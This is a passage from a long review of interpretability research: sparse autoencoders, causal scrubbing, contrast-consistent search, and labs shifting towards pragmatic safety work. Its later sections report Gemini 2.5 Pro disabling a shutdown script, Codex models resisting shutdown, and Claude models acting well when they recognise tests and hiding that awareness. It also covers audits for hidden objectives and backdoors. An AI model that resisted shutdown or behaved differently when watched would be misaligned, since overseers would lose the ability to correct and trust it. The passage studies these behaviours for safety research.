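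This fits the artificial data, where SAEs mainly found frequent features. It could also explain why large SAEs disagree more, since they have more latents available for rare features. However, the theorem assumes that training comes reasonably close to the best possible reconstruction, and the three SAEs that failed in the simpler artificial setting show that training may settle on other directions. We would also expect persistence across sizes if SAEs kept finding the same patterns in the text, so the experiment needs a random-model control like the one Heap and colleagues ran.

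### Why a clear latent can have holes

Even a stable latent with an obvious meaning may not activate on some examples of its concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose the model represents "short" as s + t, where s is a direction for "starts with S", t is a direction for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead give the "short" latent the direction (s + t)/√2, activate it at strength √2 (about 1.41), and leave the "starts with S" latent off. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues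 call this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

They confirmed it in Gemma by ablating the "short" latent, which strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the part of that latent pointing along the direction for S, ablating the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it.

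Absorption arises whenever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". A latent for deception could likewise fail to activate on one particular form of deception if the SAE also had a latent for that form. This may partly explain why SAE latents did worse than linear probes at detection.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) proposes changing the loss to remove the incentive. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct each activation several times, using only its first m₁ latents, then its first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises the sum of these errors. If the latent for "short" is outside the first group, the first group must still represent that "short" starts with S, so the general latent has to be active.

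In artificial data with parent and child features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true structure. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and did better at probing, with slightly worse reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues took this as a sign that other SAE problems might also have simple solutions. But the Matryoshka SAE was among the three that recovered only 7% to 9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' realistic setting, so reducing absorption doesn't ensure that an SAE finds the right directions.

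### Can the benchmarks recognise a better SAE?

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka SAEs also do well on the spurious correlation removal test in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. The test is based on Marks and colleagues' method of removing gender latents from a profession classifier, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

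In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked this test and five others. On artificial data, an SAE with perfect latents scored lower at removing spurious correlations than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test ablated 500 latents at once, better SAEs tended to score worse (correlation −0.64), and scores also fell during training. Targeted probe perturbation, a related test, had the same problem, and Chanin advises against using either test.

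Sparse probing was more reliable, especially a version that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study. But when Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each, only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the designs, and 4 of those 7 just measured reconstruction. He estimated that two individual scores on the older version of sparse probing, using a single latent, must differ by at least 0.035 to rule out noise. The main gap that Korznikov and colleagues reported between trained and frozen SAEs on that test was 0.03.

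Good scores are also weak evidence that another run would find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction and probing results were already close to those of the full-data SAE. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched the full-data SAE at 5 million tokens, and 29% matched at 50 million.

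Reconstruction can improve while latents become less dependable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether TopK latents in GPT-2 stayed active when they paraphrased a text. As they raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the share of rare latents that stayed active after paraphrasing fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare latents often barely make the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. Training the SAE to keep them ranked above their closest competitors raised this share by 8.8 percentage points, with little effect on reconstruction. Some rare latents may respond to wording that a paraphrase is supposed to change, so the ideal share is probably below 100%.

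Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three frozen baselines on the same data, repeat the comparison with several random seeds, and report the gap separately for each metric.

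## Which methods were given up, and for what reasons?

Researchers usually give up a method because they refute the claim it depends on, find a better method for the same job, or decide that the results don't justify the work. Only a refutation shows that the original idea was wrong. Google DeepMind published its reasons when it deprioritized sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but many teams stop without explaining why, so outsiders have to guess.

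### Neurons that each mean one thing

Before Anthropic's researchers turned to SAEs, they tried to train language models with neurons that people could read directly. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat heads and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis would explain this, since concepts whose directions overlap have to share neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to discourage this sharing during training so that nobody would have to untangle the concepts afterwards.

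They changed the activation function, the step in an MLP layer that turns each neuron's input into its output. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), uses the softmax function, which converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest numbers. Each neuron's input is then multiplied by its share:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

For the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), so a concept with its own neuron is almost unchanged. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a concept spread over many neurons becomes much weaker.

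On their own, SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. After the team added a LayerNorm, which rescales a list of activations to a standard size, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

To measure the benefit, three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading the texts that activated it most, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in 60 that could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but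 no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two kinds, so part of the gain may come from the LayerNorm.

The LayerNorm also let the network get around SoLU. It produces the same output for (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) as for (4, 0, 4, 0), so it can enlarge a spread-out concept that SoLU has shrunk. One of the researchers checked for this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about 1,000 examples by hand and found that, among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal because he knew which examples were which, but the result would be expected if the network was still using superposition. Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these hidden concepts and believe they had understood everything.

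The team later lost confidence in its measure as well. In a note added to the paper, Elhage and colleagues explained that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only what it does when it is very active. This is a serious weakness for testing SoLU, which favours large activations on single neurons and so could improve the score while leaving weaker activations as hard to interpret as before.

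These findings explain much of the move to dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. If a network needs superposition to perform well, a new activation function may only move the superposition somewhere less visible, so researchers still have to untangle the concepts after training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this by training an SAE on a one-layer transformer. They also looked at examples from the full range of activation strengths.

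Dictionary learning superseded SoLU, but the findings from SoLU models remained useful. Early layers contained neurons that assembled words from fragments or recognised a word in a particular language, with separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Late layers contained neurons that split words back into fragments for output. There is also renewed hope of working with neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and traced circuits through them. A sparse circuit is easier to study because it has fewer parts, although each neuron in it may still have several meanings.

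### A test that swaps activations

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave up causal scrubbing even though the method had done roughly what its developers wanted. In 2022 they wanted a single number for how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Causal scrubbing treats an explanation as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. Researchers replace all of those activations at once with activations from other inputs, then measure how much worse the model performs.

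One of Redwood's test cases was a small transformer trained to recognise whether the brackets in a string match, as they do in "(())". Suppose one part of the network checks whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, another part checks whether every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later on, and the network answers "balanced" only if both checks succeed.

To test this hypothesis on "(())", we can run the counting part on "())(" instead, because it also has two brackets of each kind. We can run the other part on "())", where the only opening bracket has a closing bracket after it. Everything else in the network gets a random string. Neither chosen string is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced".

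Redwood scored a hypothesis by the share of the loss (the model's error) that it recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%

The bracket model's original loss was 0.0003, and shuffling its outputs among the strings gave a baseline loss of 4.30. Scrubbing according to the hypothesis above gave a loss of 0.52, so the hypothesis recovered 88% of the difference. The figure rose to 93% when the researchers added that the counting part also checks whether the string starts with an opening bracket. When they specified in more detail how the network carries out the checks, the loss was 1.22 and the figure fell to 72%.

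The 72% score overstates the result. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and assigning every string that probability would give a loss of only 0.573. Redwood's researchers conceded this but replied that the scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so its errors add heavily to the loss. They expected it to beat the constant guess easily once its outputs were rescaled.

Redwood also tested an explanation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Dursley" has already appeared and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at "ley" that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head uses this record to find the earlier "ley" and copy it.

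In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers tested this account on a two-layer model. On words where induction tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160. Feeding the induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213, leaving a gap of 0.053 to explain. The researchers scrubbed the heads' queries (what a head looks for), keys (what each earlier position offers as a match) and values (what the head copies) separately, and then all three together. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each version of the hypothesis recovered.

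| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Uses the average attention of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also treats three heads as attending only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The standard account had identified a real mechanism, since it recovered about a third of the gap, but most of what the heads contributed depended on information from several first-layer heads and from more than one preceding token. The final hypothesis recovered far more, but it mainly specifies which information matters and doesn't describe a complete algorithm that a person could follow.

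Causal scrubbing can also accept false hypotheses. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which a hypothesis passes because its errors cancel out. If the swaps raise the loss by 0.2 on half of the inputs and lower it by 0.2 on the other half, the average does not change, and the hypothesis appears to account for all of the model's performance. The method also cannot show whether a hypothesis is specific enough, or distinguish between two hypotheses that always give the same results.

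### Why Redwood stopped

Redwood left the work mainly because its results were disappointing, not because of these flaws. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt said the team had applied causal scrubbing to a variety of published explanations and found the scores unimpressive. The team had expected to find that researchers understood these models well. Greenblatt said that they felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature", though he allowed that they might have read the papers carelessly.

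In December 2022, Shlegeris spent a week considering whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, was worth so much of Redwood's effort. The team listed problems that might require access to a model's internals. For most of these problems, the sensible first project did not involve human-understandable explanations. The team later tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and simple baselines beat their more sophisticated methods.

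Redwood dropped causal scrubbing because it no longer expected enough from the explanations the method was meant to test. One of the developers still considered it the most reasonable measure available and was glad that using it had led the team to stop that work. He suspected few others had adopted it because it was laborious to implement and made their explanations look bad. Researchers did use it on some very small models. For example, one used it to check an explanation of how a network performs modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up well.

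The low scores justify leaving the field only if a good explanation has to score high. Whether it does is the central question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Redwood researchers and Neel Nanda. The Redwood researchers estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 would predict text no better than GPT-3.5 if it recovered less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics. The unexplained part could then contain everything that made GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5, and perhaps more dangerous. They admitted they needed to check the figure.

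Nanda found this argument compelling but did not accept that explanations needed anything like 99%. He thought that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 succeeds, and that researchers might be able to study those directly. Some of the missing performance could also come from the swaps themselves, which give the rest of the network inputs it would not normally receive. Geng and colleagues' later experiments on wrongly ranked circuits support this concern.

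Even so, Nanda's best example of an explained component, an attention head that discourages GPT-2 small from repeating earlier words, fell far short of 98%. The explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version for only 30% to 40%. These numbers are a good reason not to rely on such explanations to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to stop looking for partial explanations, which may still help with a particular problem.

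### Looking for knowledge without labels

The case against contrast-consistent search (CCS) is more direct because it concerns the argument for the method. A model may repeat a common misconception even though its activations contain the right answer. An ordinary probe could learn to find that answer, but only from examples that people have labelled correctly, and people may not know the truth about the questions that matter most. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed CCS as a way to find the answer without labels.

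CCS starts with pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". To stop a probe from simply detecting the last word, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

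The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

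The early results were encouraging. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

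Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could assign p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with more than ten words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe measures only the length of the question and not whether an answer is true.

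The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each film review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS could tell positive reviews from negative ones without these words, but its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance when they were added. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

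In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice about the review, and CCS learned to predict her opinion. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where the prompt had to state her opinion repeatedly and emphatically to produce it. In another test, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the specific topic.

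The same words also misled two simpler methods that do not use the CCS loss, one based on principal component analysis. On ordinary prompts, these methods had performed about as well as CCS. This suggests that the original results came mostly from using pairs of opposite answers, which made truth the most prominent remaining difference. When something else is more prominent, the consistency conditions do not make the probe track truth instead.

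The refutation applies to the claim that consistency singles out knowledge. It does not show that models lack a representation of truth, and the sentiment of the reviews was still visible in Chinchilla's activations after the researchers added the distracting words. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) builds on this diagnosis and proposes normalising away the distractions before the search begins. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that later methods would escape the deeper problem, because a model may represent what a character such as Alice believes as consistently as it represents what is true. This is a conjecture, but developers of a new method can test it by adding a character with stated beliefs to the prompts.

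### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis works on large models by studying how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Most published circuits had come from models like GPT-2 small, which is hundreds of times smaller. The researchers focused on how Chinchilla finds the letter for the right answer, not on how it knows which answer is right.

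The standard tools, including activation patching, still worked at this size and picked out a small set of attention heads and MLP layers. Some of the heads seemed to identify the right letter partly by its position in the list, such as third. This description worked for questions with the usual letters, but only partly explained the heads' behavior when the researchers replaced those letters with random labels.

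AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) counts the study among the field's failures. The study took months of intensive work, and the components it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. The essay concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and recommends studying patterns across many neurons, an approach its author helped develop.

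The study supports the narrower conclusion that the tools scaled, but the explanation covered only a small step in answering a question and did not generalise fully even there. Months of work on one such step makes little progress towards understanding a whole model, but it could still be worthwhile if the step matters for safety or if researchers can automate the search. Lindsey and colleagues later used a transcoder to trace many circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the field still aimed to analyse circuits in large models but changed its methods. The essay is a critic's assessment of whether the results justified the effort, and it is not evidence of why the DeepMind team moved on to other work.

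### Projects that end without a paper

Redwood's reasons are known mainly from what its researchers said later, and some of the work behind them was never published. Greenblatt spent part of 2022 studying how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this behaviour because it has a large effect on a model's predictions, whereas researchers often pick behaviours that look easy to explain. He rewrote the models as sums of terms, first for the effects of single words and then for those of pairs and larger combinations, and read a lot of web text to work out what each term did.

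Greenblatt found many small heuristics, including one that depended on capital letters, and corrections that partly cancelled them. He saw no simple way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model. Shlegeris counts this work among the main reasons for the team's pessimism, but most of it remains unpublished. Other researchers therefore cannot check whether the models were that disorderly or whether the method of breaking them into terms made them look that way. Greenblatt now doubts that he was using the right level of description, and he remembers only some of the details.

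Elhage and colleagues had heard from others who struggled to interpret MLP neurons, but couldn't tell whether those researchers had studied different models, used different methods or set a higher standard for calling a neuron interpretable. They noted that negative results often go unpublished. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) partly remedies this by sharing minor findings that the team is unlikely to turn into a paper. The team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

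## How did researchers change course after the sparse autoencoder results?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly explained its change of course twice, in March and December 2025. The March decision was narrower than some accounts suggest, but in the December one the team gave up a much larger ambition. Other researchers drew different conclusions from the same failures. Some wanted to abandon the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, and others wanted to pursue it more rigorously.

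### What DeepMind decided

In March 2025, along with their results on detecting harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that their team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and they thought this expectation had been the best justification for the field's large investment. Nanda told Marks that the probing results were only one of several reasons for the decision. The team kept SAEs as a tool for investigating odd behaviour in models and flaws in datasets, and did not think everyone should stop working on them.

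Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to SAEs for a particularly important and tractable question, or after significant progress on the method's core flaws. They advised others to stop competing for slightly better reconstruction at a given sparsity, and instead to take a known flaw, find its cause and check that a fix works. The team planned to compare the internals of related models, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before they answer.

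The second announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), covered much more than SAEs. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, hoping this would eventually make advanced AI safer. It now chose to work directly on safety problems where its skills gave it an advantage, even if the work no longer looked like interpretability. One reason, according to Google DeepMind's summary of the post, was disappointing progress by both the team and others. Another was that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters now, which involves large models acting as agents and reasoning at length.

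Nanda and colleagues conceded that, strictly speaking, they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering. They did not ask everyone else to do the same, but they thought complete reverse-engineering should be one bet among many and that too few people in the field were pursuing alternatives.

### Proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues worried that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves. As a remedy, they recommended proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. For example, the auditing exercise, in which teams searched a current model for a secretly trained objective, is a proxy for catching a future model that secretly works against its developers. A proxy task can also be as small as predicting the effect of a certain intervention.

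A task is a good proxy only if success on it is evidence of progress toward the real goal. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now" but miss every model that lies more carefully. Even the auditing exercise has a similar weakness, because the teams could find some obviously suspicious training documents by searching a dataset, and nobody knows whether a real hidden objective would leave such documents behind.

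The team's main example of research without a proxy task is its own work on SAEs, which it pursued for much of 2024. It judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been a major result but was never likely, and nobody knew what to conclude from an error that was smaller but not zero. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, but felt they had learned little about this in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They learned far more from testing SAEs on probing and unlearning, although most of the results were bad.

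Korznikov and colleagues' later experiments on artificial data support this criticism. Results on proxy tasks are mixed, however. Nanda and colleagues mention a study in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, though other methods did better when the test used only English text.

DeepMind's team took its example of pragmatic research from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. SAEs did no better than this ordinary form of steering, although in 2024 DeepMind's team would have predicted that they would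 help.

Another possible explanation for the 8% figure is that the direction also represents concepts related to misalignment, so steering caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check.

### Time limits and simple methods

Some exploratory projects start without a task. For these, Nanda and colleagues recommend setting a time limit in advance, after which the researchers must show that their insights help with some proxy task. Their own team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. They would allow one fixed-length extension for a project that reaches its limit without a task, and they recommend that someone from outside the project help with the decision.

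Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind think the field probably has more than enough long, undirected research, because researchers already find it the most appealing kind of work. They accept that important discoveries might often come from such work in ways nobody could have predicted, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. Their advice comes from their experience of many projects, but a successful team elsewhere works differently. Lindsey, from that team, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. Nanda and colleagues regard the team as unusually good at exploration.

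They also recommend starting with the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down while solving maths problems in a computer terminal. It ran a command to get each new problem, and its instructions included a warning that the next use of this command would shut it down before it had finished them all. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

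The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, although its behaviour looks like self-preservation. It could not follow both its maths instructions and the instruction to allow shutdown, and it sometimes put the maths first. The team tested this explanation without needing to examine activations, by adding to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence. The model then complied every time.

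The experiment shows that a clearer instruction was enough to stop this model from resisting shutdown. It is weaker evidence that confusion was the whole cause, because a model with a mild preference for carrying on might also obey a strict order. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's team could not investigate those models because they are closed.

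### More SAEs from the same team

In December 2025 the team also released a larger collection of SAEs than its previous one, described in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. It covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has at least twelve SAEs, covering three places in the layer, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. The team trained the SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka loss and also included transcoders. In the announcement, the team repeats that it has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools, but hopes others will find these ones useful.

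The release is consistent with the March decision, which left room for using SAEs. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) express more interest in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour than in designing new SAEs. Their evaluation still relies heavily on reconstruction and on how well a language model can describe the latents. They list comparisons with simple baselines on practical tasks as an open problem. That is reasonable for a team supplying a tool to others, but users cannot infer from the published scores that these SAEs will beat a linear probe.

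### The case for understanding everything

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding a network, which DeepMind's team had given up. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing messages. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the programmer everything at once, including mistaken assumptions. Full understanding would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might for an honest model and a scheming one.

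Gao also argues that advanced AI may differ greatly from current models, and a fix that works for unknown reasons may then stop working without warning. People who know why a fix works are more likely to foresee when it will fail.

His evidence comes from models his team trained from scratch to have sparse circuits. The name-completion (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small has 1,664 attention channels, 64 in each of its 26 heads, and leaves out the MLP layers. The new models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks of roughly similar complexity. A researcher can often fully understand one of the new models' circuits in a day.

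The team also tested these circuits more strictly than Wang and colleagues had tested theirs. It replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value over general training text, whereas the IOI averages came from sentences with the same pattern. This addresses part of the problem Elhage and colleagues had with SoLU models, because a circuit that still works after the rest of the network has lost its information cannot be relying on concepts hidden elsewhere.

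Gao acknowledges that the test is still weaker than causal scrubbing, and that neurons chosen at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures the team can think of. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress, and proposes a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 as a target. The method cannot scale to the largest models, so its value for understanding them depends on whether patterns found in the small models recur in the large ones.

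One commenter on the post doubted that anyone could understand a whole model, because a model inherits much of the world's detail. Answering even one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network changes the answer. Another commenter objected to the pragmatic side because developers who correct models whenever an internal signal looks bad may teach the models to hide that signal, whereas a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Gao presents the post as his own opinion, and it does not commit OpenAI's team.

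### The case against the mechanistic programme

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott had argued in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that the whole mechanistic programme rests on a mistake. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If a description that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same. Much of a model's size is therefore probably needed for cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would leave out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

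Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying networks the way scientists study other complex systems. Meteorologists, for example, predict the weather without following every molecule. Models often keep their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that patterns across many components matter more than any single component. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers find and change such patterns. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

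They support the argument with a list of methods that looked promising at first. One is feature visualisation, in which researchers generate images that strongly activate a neuron. The clearest images seem to show recognisable things such as whiskers, but typical ones are often too strange to connect with any concept.

The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of an entire model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, such as Gao's small circuits, unless people treat that explanation as complete. Hendrycks and Hiscott also overstate parts of the record. They write that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, when in March it had deprioritised fundamental SAE research, and they present the randomisation test as a failure of saliency maps in general, although plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Their alternative needs some of the same tests,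 because a pattern across many neurons may also track a concept in only one dataset. They would give mechanistic work fewer resources and plan on the assumption that it will fail, but they do not ask researchers to stop it entirely.

### A defence with one concession

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answered common objections one at a time. To the claim that networks are too complex to explain, he replied that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Hendrycks and Hiscott use biology to make the opposite point, because nobody would explain an organism by starting with its subatomic particles. The analogy supports both sides because biologists study both molecules and whole animals, choosing the level that suits the question.

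Potts also rejected the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better ImageNet classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Research on how transformers represent word order helped make today's very long inputs possible.

These examples show that studying a network's internals is sometimes useful. But Potts counts informal analysis of how networks learn as interpretability, so a reader could accept most of his list and still doubt that research on circuits or SAEs is worth the effort. Induction heads are the best evidence for mechanistic interpretability in particular, because mechanistic researchers found them.

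Potts conceded that he had no success story for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, none of this involved analysing circuits. Potts said that if his own livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to fail eventually. The Sonnet 4.5 audit that Nanda and colleagues described four months later comes closer to a success story, though it needed only a steering direction, not an account of a circuit.

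### Training models to do the explaining

A fourth answer was to let another model do the interpreting. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) agrees with the pragmatic approach that results should be measurable, but argues that pragmatic work pays too little attention to how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones. It also argues that the ambitious approach is indirect and may be hopeless. It proposes choosing a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, training an AI assistant on a large amount of data for that task, and designing the assistant so that people can extract what it has learned.

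The post's example is a predictive concept decoder. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder receives only this list. The system first learns to predict the model's output from its activations on web text, then to answer questions about the model. On this view, a sparse list is useful because people can inspect it, whether or not it matches the model's true features.

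The post predicts that, with enough data and computing power, such an assistant would come to understand the model completely. But an assistant could make good predictions without that understanding. Activations carry traces of the input, as the random copies of BERT showed, so the assistant could work out roughly what the model had read and guess a likely response. The post also suggests training assistants to identify neurons whose ablation turns a behaviour on or off. Guessing from the text would help much less with that task.

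Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed a related method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. That objective doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable, and DeepMind's team had learned little about SAEs from measuring reconstruction.

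But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on practical work. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and independent methods supported these findings. AI agents that used the descriptions also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The Opus 4.6 audit is the more valuable evidence, because success on planted behaviours may not carry over to other tasks.

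### What laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic announced a change of priorities similar to DeepMind's. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that models do not state and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

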